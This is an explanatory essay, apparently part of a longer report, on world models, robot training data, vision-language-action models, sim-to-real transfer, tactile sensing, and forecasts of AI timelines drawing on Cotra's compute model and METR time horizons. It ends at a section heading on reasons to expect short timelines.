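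A model that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to actions, is called a world model. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 with actions, used its predictions to control robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. A person supplied a picture of the goal. The system then tried out many possible actions in the model and chose the one that minimised

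distance = |predicted representation after the action − representation of the goal|

The arm carried out this action, the camera took a new picture, and the system planned again. In one of the laboratories, the system was compared with Cosmos, a world model that generates video, and Octo, which imitates recorded robot movements. Each per-task figure below comes from ten trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC (percent) | Cosmos (percent) | Octo (percent) |
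|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Grasp a box | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes | Does not plan this way |

These results are good evidence that a robot can plan without generating pictures of the future, and that this saves a lot of time. They are weaker evidence about which kind of model represents the scene better, because Cosmos was so slow that it could try only a tenth as many actions. Ten trials is also a very small sample. V-JEPA 2-AC did better at moving a cup than at grasping one, even though moving it includes grasping it.

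The robot also had considerable help. In the comparison, both world models planned only one action ahead, so a person had to provide pictures of the intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup. Planning the whole task would be much harder. With only ten possible actions at each of the task's 18 steps, there would be 10¹⁸ possible sequences, and prediction errors would accumulate along the way. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2.1's more detailed representation improved the success rate of grasping by 20 percent, but better perception does not remove the need for intermediate goals.

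### Generating worlds to practise in

One advantage of a world model that generates pictures is that a person or another AI system can explore its output. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates a virtual world from a written description. According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), a user can move through this world in real time at 24 frames a second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes. The previous version, Genie 2, had a theoretical limit of 60 seconds and often began to make mistakes much earlier, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*. Genie 3 also lets the user change the world while exploring it, through what DeepMind calls "promptable world events".

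Genie 3 generates one frame at a time, using up to a minute of earlier detail, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*. If a user walks past a red door and comes back 30 seconds later, the model has to generate the door again and make it match. A conventional game avoids this difficulty by storing the door's position and colour.

In January 2026 Google opened an experimental version to paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) describes giving it a photograph of migrant workers that Dorothea Lange took in the 1930s. The user could walk around inside the scene and turn to see what was behind the camera, where the model had generated a convincing but invented landscape in the style of the period. This is a strength for entertainment but a risk for training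 an agent, which may learn how things work in the model's invented scenes rather than in the real world.

DeepMind intends Genie 3's generated worlds for training agents. On a smaller scale, agents in the Dreamer experiments learned to play games by practising largely inside a model's predictions, and then succeeded in the real games. Those models had been trained on the same games, so they could learn the rules from data. There is still little public evidence that practice in Genie 3's much more varied worlds improves an agent's performance outside them. The worlds also stay consistent for only a few minutes, which is short compared with the tasks developers most want to automate, and someone still has to supply a verifier for each world.

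### Learning rules by watching

A model can produce realistic video without having learned rules that it can apply elsewhere. In November 2026, Baek and colleagues released a benchmark designed to test whether a learner can discover such rules purely by watching. The learner sees pairs of pictures, one before a change and one after. Each picture is a grid of 15 by 15 coloured cells. A hidden program makes the change in one or more steps, such as rotating the topmost object and then moving it to the right. Nobody tells the learner what the operations are or which pairs share a program.

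The benchmark has eight levels, with longer programs at higher levels. A learner may study 250,000 pairs at each level and then takes a test of 10,000 tasks. In each task, the learner sees two to five pairs made by the same program and has to apply that program to a new grid. Every cell of the answer has to be correct, and the learner needs a score of 80 percent to reach the next level.

None of the seven main systems got beyond the second level. The best, NEO, builds its explanations from a shared set of learned operations. It passed the first level when the picture contained only one object, but not when it contained several. GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 51 and 64 percent on the first level, depending on the version of the test.

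The language models, including Sol, did not train on the 250,000 pairs. They had to reason from the few examples in each task, so Sol's result does not show how well a language model learns by watching. Sol is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3. The results for systems that trained on the pairs are better evidence about learning from observation, although these systems are much smaller than frontier models and the grids are far simpler than real video.

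One of those systems inferred latent actions as described above. In almost a quarter of the simplest single-object tasks, it explained every example correctly but gave the wrong answer for the new grid, because it had found a code that fitted only those pictures and not a reusable operation. A learner that was given the operations in advance passed all eight levels of the simplest version. Discovering the operations therefore seems to be a major part of the difficulty, at least with one object.

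With two objects, NEO often made the right change to the wrong one, as it did in 25 percent of the tasks in which a single step changed only one object. In one task it changed the rightmost object, when the rule was to change the first in reading order. Both rules fitted the examples in that task. The training pairs always selected objects by reading order, which was evidence against the rightmost rule, but NEO had not learned this from watching. A learner that could rearrange the objects and run the hidden program again could have told the two rules apart with a single trial.

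## Robots: data, touch and physical trial and error

Unlike the learners in Baek and colleagues' benchmark, a robot can move the objects and see what happens. Very little of this kind of experience has been recorded. Developers of language models could collect emails, manuals and novels that people had already written, but when people tie shoelaces and wash dishes every day, nothing records how their fingers move or how hard they press. Factory robots run on commands that a computer could store, but their owners save little of this data, and a robot that makes the same weld all day would add almost nothing after the first hour.

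### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest dataset from remotely steered robots covered about one year. At that rate of collection, he writes, a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away.

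His essay cites a social-media post for the conversion, but common assumptions give a similar figure. Take Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens and the rates that Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, uses, which are 1.3 tokens per word and 300 words a minute:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ≈ 38 billion minutes ≈ 73,000 years

This reader never sleeps. At 220 words a minute, the answer would be 100,000 years.

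The comparison treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot work, although a robot's cameras and joints produce far more data in that time. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists a model, LingBot-VA, that trained on about 16,000 hours of robot recordings and processed 1.4 trillion tokens. Llama 3's text is 40,000 times as large measured in hours, but only 11 times as large measured in tokens. The token ratio understates the gap, because most of the robot tokens repeat the scene from a moment before. Nobody knows how much robot data would be enough, and Goldberg expects robots to need more than language models did.

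The table shows the size of several collections in years of non-stop recording. The figures for YouTube and Ambi Robotics come from Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics. *HumanScale* (2026) gives the figures for HumanNet and the public robot datasets.

| Collection | Hours | Years | Includes robot commands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's text, as reading time | 640 million | 73,000 | No |
| YouTube | 310 million | 35,000 | No |
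| HumanNet, video of human activity | 1 million | 114 | No |
| Ambi Robotics, package handling | 190,000 | 22 | Yes, for a narrow range of work |
| All public robot datasets | 20,000 | 2.3 | Yes |

Goldberg's conclusion also assumes that collection never speeds up. Suppose an hour of steering a robot costs $40, including wages, equipment and repairs. Then 640 million hours would cost about $26 billion, somewhat more than the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. If 320,000 operators worked 2,000 hours each, they would finish in a year. That would be a huge undertaking, but it shows that the 100,000-year figure is not a forecast. A bigger difficulty would be finding enough different tasks for 320,000 people to do with their robots.

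A blog post, *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, is more optimistic. It aims for 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of Llama 2's training set, and counts only one useful token per video frame at ten frames a second. A single robot would need about 6,300 years, which the post raises to 70,000 to allow for idle time and worthless data. It then assumes a fleet of 1,000 robots, and that simulation and human video each make the robot data go ten times as far:

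70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

The post concedes that the two tenfold savings may not combine. The project would take seven years if only one worked, and 70 if neither did. The estimate therefore depends mainly on how well cheaper data can replace recordings from real robots.

### From camera image to motor command

Developers use most of this data to train vision-language-action models (VLAs), which Kadam and Parsa (2026) survey in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. They start with a pretrained model that can process pictures and text, then train it further to control a robot. The model receives the current camera images, an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and it outputs a movement.

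RT-2, the first vision-language-action model (VLA), released in 2023, expressed movements as tokens. Suppose a joint can turn between −10 and +10 degrees in one step, and the designers divide this range into 256 equal bins. A turn of +3 degrees is 65% of the way along the range, so it falls in the 167th bin. The model learns from recorded demonstrations to predict that bin, much as it learned to predict the next word in text.

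Bins work badly for fast, delicate movements, so many newer models add a smaller network that starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a smooth motion. This network can choose one of several good motions rather than averaging them. If half the demonstrations pass a vase on the left and half on the right, a robot that followed the average path would knock it over.

Large models are also too slow to compute each action separately, so they compute a batch at a time. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 takes 64 milliseconds to compute 16 actions, and the robot takes 133 milliseconds to carry them out at 120 a second. The robot can therefore keep moving while the model computes the next batch.

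Pretraining gives the model some idea of what a cup and a sink are, but it seems to replace little of the robot data it needs. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tested this in 2025 by leaving out parts of the training data for its model π0.5. Data from other robots and environments was important for work in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects that were missing from the robot data, but its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

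### Steering robots and filming people

In teleoperation, a person moves a set of controls, the robot copies the movement, and a computer records the images and joint positions. The recordings match the robot's body exactly, but eight hours of work yields only eight hours of data, as Goldberg notes in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). *HumanScale* puts the cost of even a cheap station at about $20,000, excluding the operator's pay.

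Varied data takes more work to collect. For a dataset called DROID, 50 people on three continents recorded robots in realistic settings, including graduate students' homes. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, one of them spent a lot of time driving robots around in rented vans. The effort seems worthwhile, since an early Google project with 130,000 recorded attempts found that diversity of data mattered more than quantity. Quantity also helps, though. In 2026 LingBot-VLA's developers reported steady improvement as they increased their steered data from 3,000 hours to 20,000.

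Teaching a trained model one more task takes much less data. *HABIT* (2026) used about 200 recordings per task, or roughly one to three hours. In some of its tasks, a person points at what the robot should pick up. The data collectors varied how long the person waited before pointing, so that the robot could not learn to act on the spoken instruction alone.

People can collect training data without a robot by doing a task with a handheld gripper that has a camera attached. *PRIME W0* (2026) describes a training mix of about 10,000 hours, with 60 percent from steered robots, 30 percent from handheld grippers and 10 percent from simulation. The handheld recordings cover more places but lack the view from a fixed camera that shows the whole scene. The developers therefore hid that view at random during training so that the model also learned to work without it.

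Ordinary video of people working is by far the most plentiful source of data, but it contains no robot commands, doesn't show the forces involved, and shows hands that differ from a robot's. Goldberg adds that nobody can yet recover finger movements from flat video precisely enough. Developers partly avoid the problem by inferring latent actions from video and then training on a smaller amount of data from steered robots. WholeBodyVLA, released in December 2025, learned this way from first-person video. It completed an average of 78 percent of its tasks on a humanoid robot, compared with 57 percent for the best VLA it was tested against and 64 percent for a system of separate modules. It also had its own controller for walking and squatting, so the video may account for only part of the difference.

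*HumanScale* goes further and argues that first-person human video can be better than robot data for pretraining. That would help developers a lot, because HumanNet alone contains more than 800,000 hours of such video. A robot would still need some practice with its own body after pretraining.

### Simulation, and why varying it helps

A simulator records every command, restores the starting state exactly, and can run many copies faster than real time. Qwen-VLA, a 2026 model, was trained on 7.2 million simulated attempts as well as real ones. Goldberg says simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grasping depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

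The difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in reality is called the sim-to-real gap. A small calculation shows how it arises. To lift a glass between two fingers, each finger must press with a force of at least

weight ÷ (2 × friction)

If the glass weighs 3 newtons and the simulator sets friction at 0.5, a grip force of 3 newtons is enough to hold it, and the robot may learn to use exactly that. If friction on the real glass is only 0.3, holding it takes 5 newtons, so it slips when the robot grips with 3.

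Developers can respond by randomly changing the simulator's settings between attempts. If friction varies between 0.2 and 0.8, a robot that learns one grip for every case has to press with 7.5 newtons, which will hold the real glass. No single simulation has to be accurate, as long as the real values fall within the range. But this makes the robot overcautious, and the same grip might crush a paper cup. A better policy would begin gently and press harder if the cup slipped, but the robot would have to detect the slip.

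The same technique works for appearances. RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots, varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions. In 2025, LeVERB, a system for humanoids, was trained on 154 recorded movements, each rendered in 100 variations. It succeeded in 58.5 percent of trials on a benchmark of more than 150 tasks, nearly eight times the rate of a simple alternative. The benchmark came from the same project as the training data, so it is a fairly easy test of transfer.

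Mixing in a little real data also helps close the gap. The robot GPT blog post describes a 2025 project in which NVIDIA researchers and others combined 10 real demonstrations of a task with about 1,000 simulated ones. According to the post, this ratio probably wouldn't hold indefinitely, and its final estimate assumes a tenfold saving instead of a hundredfold one.

### Unfamiliar homes and moved objects

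*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which describes Physical Intelligence's April 2026 model, makes the strongest claims about robots working in new surroundings. The model followed varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It also folded a T-shirt with a robot that had no laundry in its training data, and did as well as expert operators did when they first tried the task by steering that robot. It loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer when given spoken step-by-step coaching, and the developers could then train it on the coaching so that it did the task alone. The results are impressive, but the company tested its own model, and an expert's first attempt is a much lower standard than an expert's usual performance.

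Results from simulation show how fragile earlier models were. LIBERO, the most widely reported benchmark for VLAs, uses fixed scenes, and the best models now score around 98 percent. Two test suites changed those scenes:

| Change to the scene | Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved slightly | OpenVLA and π0 | Over 90 percent | 0 percent |
| Objects moved slightly | π0.5 | Not comparable | 38 percent on one group of tasks |
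| New camera angle or starting position | Several, including π0 | About 95 percent | Under 30 percent |

Many of the models also largely ignored the instruction. They had evidently memorised movements that suited the original scenes. Kadam and Parsa report these failures for models from 2024 and 2025. π0.7 may do better, but a high LIBERO score would not show that it does.

Another approach, which needs much less robot data, is to have a language model write a program for the robot, look at images of what went wrong, and repair the code. One such system, ASPIRE, was tested on the version of LIBERO with moved objects. Li and colleagues report that its average success rate rose from 14 to 62 percent when it could inspect each step and keep a library of working routines, and by another 10 percentage points when it also searched through many variants of its programs. The program measures where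 the pot's handle is each time, so moving the pot matters less. However, the program still depends on existing routines for seeing and grasping, and the test ran in simulation.

Trials on real robots are slow, so researchers often run only a few, such as the ten per task in V-JEPA 2. Eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. RoboArena addresses this by having evaluators at seven institutions compare two models at a time without knowing which is which. With more than 600 comparisons, it ranked models more accurately than a single laboratory did. But a ranking only shows which models are better than others, so it can't establish whether any of them is good enough to work unsupervised in an unfamiliar kitchen.

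The variety of robot data may matter more than the number of hours. DreamZero, a model that predicts video and actions together, trained on about 500 hours of deliberately varied robot data. Its developers report that it made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places. It adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of unstructured play. Partial progress is easier than completing a task, but the result suggests that measuring data in years, as Goldberg does, is a poor way to judge what a robot needs.

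### Does dexterity require touch?

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. Brooks founded companies that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and thousands of factory robots. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids for investment. Tesla's workers were wearing helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they did chores, and a rival, Figure, also planned to teach robots from first-person video, but neither method records touch.

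Machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and text. Brooks argues that in each case engineers had already worked out how to capture the signal and which parts of it people need, because they wanted to transmit or store it. Telephone engineers, for example, found how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it. Nobody has done this for touch, so a learning system has no comparable recordings to start from.

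Brooks also presents evidence that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. He concludes that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" and that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from profitable use.

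The match experiment supports him only in part, because the woman eventually lit the match. She could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips. The experiment shows that touch makes a person much faster and more reliable, which matters a great deal in a factory, but not that the task is impossible without touch.

Robots with cameras have since done more than his argument suggests. π0.7 receives images and joint positions but no touch signal, yet Ai and colleagues report that it makes espresso, folds laundry and peels vegetables. Joint positions can substitute for touch to some extent. If a gripper starts to close but stops 4 centimetres short, it is probably holding something. The camera may also show a cloth stretching or a cup beginning to tilt.

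Brooks anticipated some of this. He quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels needs only a grip that opens and closes, little force and a precision of 1 to 3 centimetres, and that a camera can see whether the grip is good. Holson's harder examples include hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and fastening at least one button. Peeling vegetables probably falls between these in difficulty, since the blade must keep pressing on an uneven surface. So cameras seem to be enough for a wider range of useful work than Brooks allowed, but his case remains strong for small, hidden or slippery things that fingers cover while handling them.

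Touch sensors exist, including soft fingertips with a small camera inside that films how the surface deforms. But most vision-language-action models in Kadam and Parsa's survey still work with images, an instruction and joint positions, and touch data has no common format comparable to the video file. Brooks considers one project from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a step in the right direction. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot's fingers copy the operator's movements, and sensors in the robot hand record what it touches. The operator feels resistance at the joints but not texture or slip at the fingertips, so even this method captures only part of what a person would use.

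### Practising on real machines

A robot that has learned from demonstrations can improve by trying the task itself. In the earlier coding example, 1,000 copies of an environment produced 72,000 scored attempts a day. If a robot needs two minutes for an attempt and one to put everything back, it can make 480 attempts in 24 hours, so matching that rate would take 150 robots. At $20,000 for each robot's station, the total would be $3 million, which a large company could easily afford. But if one attempt in 500 broke something, the fleet would break 144 things a day. Motors and grippers also wear out, and nobody can run a real robot at a hundred times normal speed.

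Resetting the scene is often the most tedious part of robot trials. A program can restore a deleted file, but someone has to pick up spilled rice or crumple a folded shirt again. AutoEval, a system for testing robots, detects success and resets the scene automatically, so it can run day and night. Its scores closely match those from human-supervised tests. Automatic resets are easier for tasks the robot can reverse, such as opening a drawer, than for those it can't, such as cracking an egg.

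A crumpled shirt also never lands the same way twice, so it is hardly possible to compare attempts from an identical start, as GRPO does. RECAP, the method behind Physical Intelligence's model π*0.6 of November 2025, avoids the need for identical starts by using a second network to estimate progress, like the networks that give language models partial credit, so each action gets its own advantage. The policy learns to distinguish high-advantage actions from low-advantage ones, and the developers then prompt it to produce the former. The training data combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from experts who step in when it makes mistakes. On the hardest of its tasks, which included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes, RECAP more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

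π0.7 makes failed attempts useful in a simpler way. People mark mistakes and give each recording a quality score from 1 to 5, and the model receives these labels along with the instruction. In use, the developers ask for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. Without the labels, the model would learn to imitate the bad recordings as readily as the good ones. But the labels take human work, and automatic judges of robot tasks are still unreliable. In one analysis that Li and colleagues cite, about a quarter of failed attempts involved a success condition that the instruction had not mentioned or that contradicted it.

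Goldberg proposes collecting training data from robots while they do paid work for customers. Ambi's machines sort packages using learned skills, plus conventional engineering for tasks like calculating the joint angles needed to reach a point. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. Over four years, the machines together handled more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, which helped the company develop a second machine that stacks packages. Waymo's robot taxis collect driving data in a similar way.

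This is the most practical way to pay for a lot of real experience, though Goldberg has a financial interest in it. It works only where a half-competent robot is already worth having, such as in a warehouse that can tolerate a few dropped parcels an hour. A household would not accept a few dropped plates. Robots are therefore likely to gather experience first in repetitive work with sturdy objects, and much later in trades such as plumbing, where every job is different and a mistake can flood the house.

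## Whether these obstacles make timelines long

Robots may need many years of paid work before they can fix a leaking pipe, but a system could do intellectual work long before that. A forecast of when such a system will arrive must include the time needed to find good enough learning methods, build the rewards and environments, and run the training.

Byrnes makes roughly this division for AI that learns as a brain does. He thinks researchers could plausibly work out the learning algorithms within a decade or two. He says a good enough reward system might come quickly but could turn out to be very hard. He expects debugging, scaling up and training to add "only a couple years". When pressed for a total, he gives 5 to 25 years from January 2026 (2031 to 2051) for a superintelligent system, but adds that it might take more or less time.

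The shrug is reasonable, because nobody can predict when a discovery will come. The costs of the other two jobs are easier to estimate. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, puts the industry's capital spending on AI this year at about $600 billion. A million practice tasks at $2,000 each would cost about 0.3 percent of that, and the $26 billion for 640 million hours of steering robots is about 4 percent. If timelines are long, a missing method or slow feedback is a more likely reason than the price of teaching.

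### Must an upbringing take twenty years?

People need about twenty years to become competent adults, so it is tempting to think that a machine learning from experience would need as long. At 16 waking hours a day, twenty years come to

20 × 365 × 16 = 116,800 hours

Ten thousand copies of a system, pooling everything they learned, would accumulate that much experience in about 12 hours.

This figure assumes a learner as efficient as a person. If the machine needed 100,000 times as much experience, roughly the ratio for text, 10,000 copies would take 133 years, but a million copies would take only 16 months. Poor sample efficiency therefore makes an upbringing more expensive, but makes it slow only if developers can't run enough copies.

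Driving is a real example. A learner in Florida must log 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so the cars have driven over 130,000 times as far, not counting billions of miles in simulation. The learner also spent about sixteen years seeing and moving before the first lesson. Because many cars drive at once, Waymo's system has gathered what Transformer calls hundreds of human lifetimes of driving in far less than one lifetime.

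Pooling has a limit, though, because some lessons depend on earlier ones. If the 10,000 copies pooled their learning once a minute, the 12-hour upbringing would contain about 700 updates, whereas a child has more than 7,000 days, each of which can build on the last. A few hundred large updates can improve a pretrained model considerably, as the 200 rounds of RL in Cheng, Huang and colleagues' work did. But a system starting from nothing would probably need many more, so twelve hours is best taken as a lower limit.

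AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* gives a related reason why long tasks are hard to practise, which is the time they take. Playing a billion video games of ten hours each would take ten billion hours. A million copies could do this in about 14 months, so time alone does not rule out this much practice. The lack of a billion different games, which the article also mentions, is a harder problem.

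Running more copies of an AI system does not help when results take years to appear. Suppose a system is testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. Its copies could start 10,000 trials on the same day, but every trial would still take five years, and a second round based on the results would take another five. People face the same delay and mostly avoid it by using records. A young doctor learns which treatments work from trials that finished before she qualified, and a model can read the same trials. The delay is therefore most serious for new knowledge, and for skills such as running a company, where the records leave out much of what the founder knew.

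### Late feedback in Cotra's 2020 model

The best-known attempt to include this delay in a forecast is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when developers could afford the computation to train "transformative AI". In a 2021 AXRP interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defines this as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

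Cotra used the human brain as a guide to how much computation such a system would need. For the cases based on training a neural network, the estimate has the form

training computation = computation per second × seconds per sample × number of samples

A "second" in this formula is the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second. The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is how much data a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets this feedback with the next word, after about a second. If a change could be judged only after the model had run a business for a year, each sample would take a year, or about 31.6 million seconds. With everything else equal, training would need about 30 million times as much computation.

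The number of years this adds depends on how fast "effective" computation grows, through both extra hardware and more efficient algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, while the measured rate has been about 10.7 times. Growth by a factor of 30 million takes about 13 years at the first rate and 7 at the second.

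Her medians for the two harder cases show how pessimistic the model could be. The table assumes constant growth from the roughly 10²³ operations that GPT-3 required in 2020, which is simpler than her own projection.

| Feedback arrives after | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days (medium horizon) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
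| Weeks to decades (long horizon) | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |

The last column shows that the growth rate mattered about as much as the horizon, but it shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because developers can't multiply their hardware several times a year until 2035. Cotra's main error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30 percent a year when it turned out to be about 200 percent. She based her estimate largely on one paper about image recognition, and acknowledged that she had spent the least time on this part. Astral Codex Ten reports that one analyst, John Crox, put the measured rates into a later version of the model and got 2030, compared with Cotra's original median of around 2050.

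Astral Codex Ten also argues that the choice of horizon hardly affects the result, because the extreme cases cancel out when averaged. That is true of the average, but someone who thinks the long-horizon case is correct has no reason to average it with the others.

The horizon term has had mixed support since. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* discusses RL experiments that confirmed the multiplier can vary a lot between environments. But the model also assumes that a system has to learn a long task through equally long feedback. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagrees with this assumption in *AI Timelines*, a written discussion with Cotra. He expects that a lot of training on short tasks and a little on long ones will work, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. Cotra (2022) moved toward this view in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The potential of training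 on short tasks was one of her reasons for giving a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050.

### What METR's horizons show

If long tasks required equally long feedback, models should have become excellent at short tasks and then stalled. METR's time horizons partly test this. They measure the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is different from Cotra's term. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by Cotra, who now works at METR, puts the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. By July, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours.

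Horizons doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and have doubled about every four months since. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the two rates give these dates:

| Horizon at 50 percent success | Doublings needed | If each takes 4 months | If each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 3.8 | May 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | Summer 2028 | Mid-2030 |

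So growth in time horizons has not stalled. However, its rate of about eight times a year is close to the 10.7 times a year at which effective computation has grown. Longer tasks may therefore still take much more computation to learn, in line with Cotra's model, and developers may have been able to supply it. In that case horizons would grow more slowly once computation did. *METR Time Horizons*, which puts the recent rate at ten times a year, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when RL makes up a sizeable share of computing costs and can no longer expand so easily. It still gives a median of three years to AGI.

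The measurements have also become imprecise. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The newer set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The 95 percent interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, so starting from one instead of the other moves every date in the table's four-month column by more than a year.

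Another of Wiblin's reasons for caution is that the people who set METR's baseline were new to the code, and someone who knew it well might need a tenth of the time. That would reduce 12 hours to 1.2, which would take 3.3 doublings to make up, or 13 months at the recent rate. When growth is exponential, even a large correction of this kind delays the date only modestly.

Reliability is harder to correct for. If a model were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, then

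chance of success = 0.5^(task length ÷ horizon)

With a horizon of 12 hours, the model would succeed 90 percent of the time on tasks of up to 1.8 hours, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of up to ten minutes. Improving from 50 to 99 percent on the same tasks would take about six doublings, or two years at the recent rate. But failures are more concentrated in particular tasks than the formula implies. Wiblin reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks with an average success rate of 50 percent, a model always completes a third, sometimes completes a third and never completes the rest. More attempts would help only with the middle third. The tasks a model never completes probably require something it has not learned, and the formula doesn't predict when it will learn that.

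Every METR task also comes from software engineering, cybersecurity or machine learning, where tests and error messages provide feedback every few minutes. A day-long programming job can therefore have a very short horizon in Cotra's sense. METR's results are good evidence that models can carry out long tasks made of checkable steps, but little evidence about her pessimistic case, in which nobody finds out for a year whether the work was good. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* illustrates the importance of checking. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but only hours or days at 90 percent reliability.

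Longer tasks may eventually become easier relative to their length. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that companies routinely divide year-long projects among teams, while nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. If every long project were a chain of shorter ones, agents that could reliably work for 80 hours could make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. It would also work better for building an online shop than for a mathematician's year of struggling with one conjecture.

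### Reasons to expect a long wait

People who expect AGI to take a long time usually think some necessary ability won't come from more of the same training, but they disagree about which one.

The obstacle Patel emphasizes is that language models do not learn on the job. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he rejects the idea that large companies make little use of the models because their managers are too conservative. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short language tasks, which ought to suit a language model, but the experience lengthened his timelines because the models did not learn what he wanted. A human assistant would have been worse on the first day but would have learned.

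Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher, was concerned with reliability. According to Wiblin, he called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and said they would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin describes this as a complete reversal. Karpathy did reverse his view on coding, but the remarks Wiblin quotes don't mention AGI, so they don't show that he came to expect AGI sooner.

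LeCun objects to learning about the world mainly from text. Transformer reports that Sutskever thinks the field has returned to an "age of research" after five years in which making models bigger was enough. Many researchers seem to share these doubts. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 percent of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

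These opinions deserve weight, but they are more about how AGI will arrive than when. A respondent could reject current approaches and still expect a better one in three years. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and GPT-4 followed six years later. With far more money and computing power available now, a new method could spread faster. But researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still have no general cure, so a clearly identified problem can last for decades.

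Recent experience also counts against the idea that each missing ability has to be developed separately. Agents improved sharply at the end of 2025, and Wiblin could find no progress on continual learning or world models that explained it. As far as he can tell, more data and computation made each step more reliable, until long chains of steps began to succeed. Transformer, though sympathetic to the sceptics, says there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

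The combination of late feedback and poor verifiers is a more convincing reason to expect a long wait, and it applies even if scaling continues. Models could keep improving at everything a program can check but progress slowly in management, diplomacy or original science, where results take years and the available judges are unreliable. METR's trend and the jump in coding ability are not evidence against this, because both concern work that gives quick feedback.

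### Reasons to expect a short one

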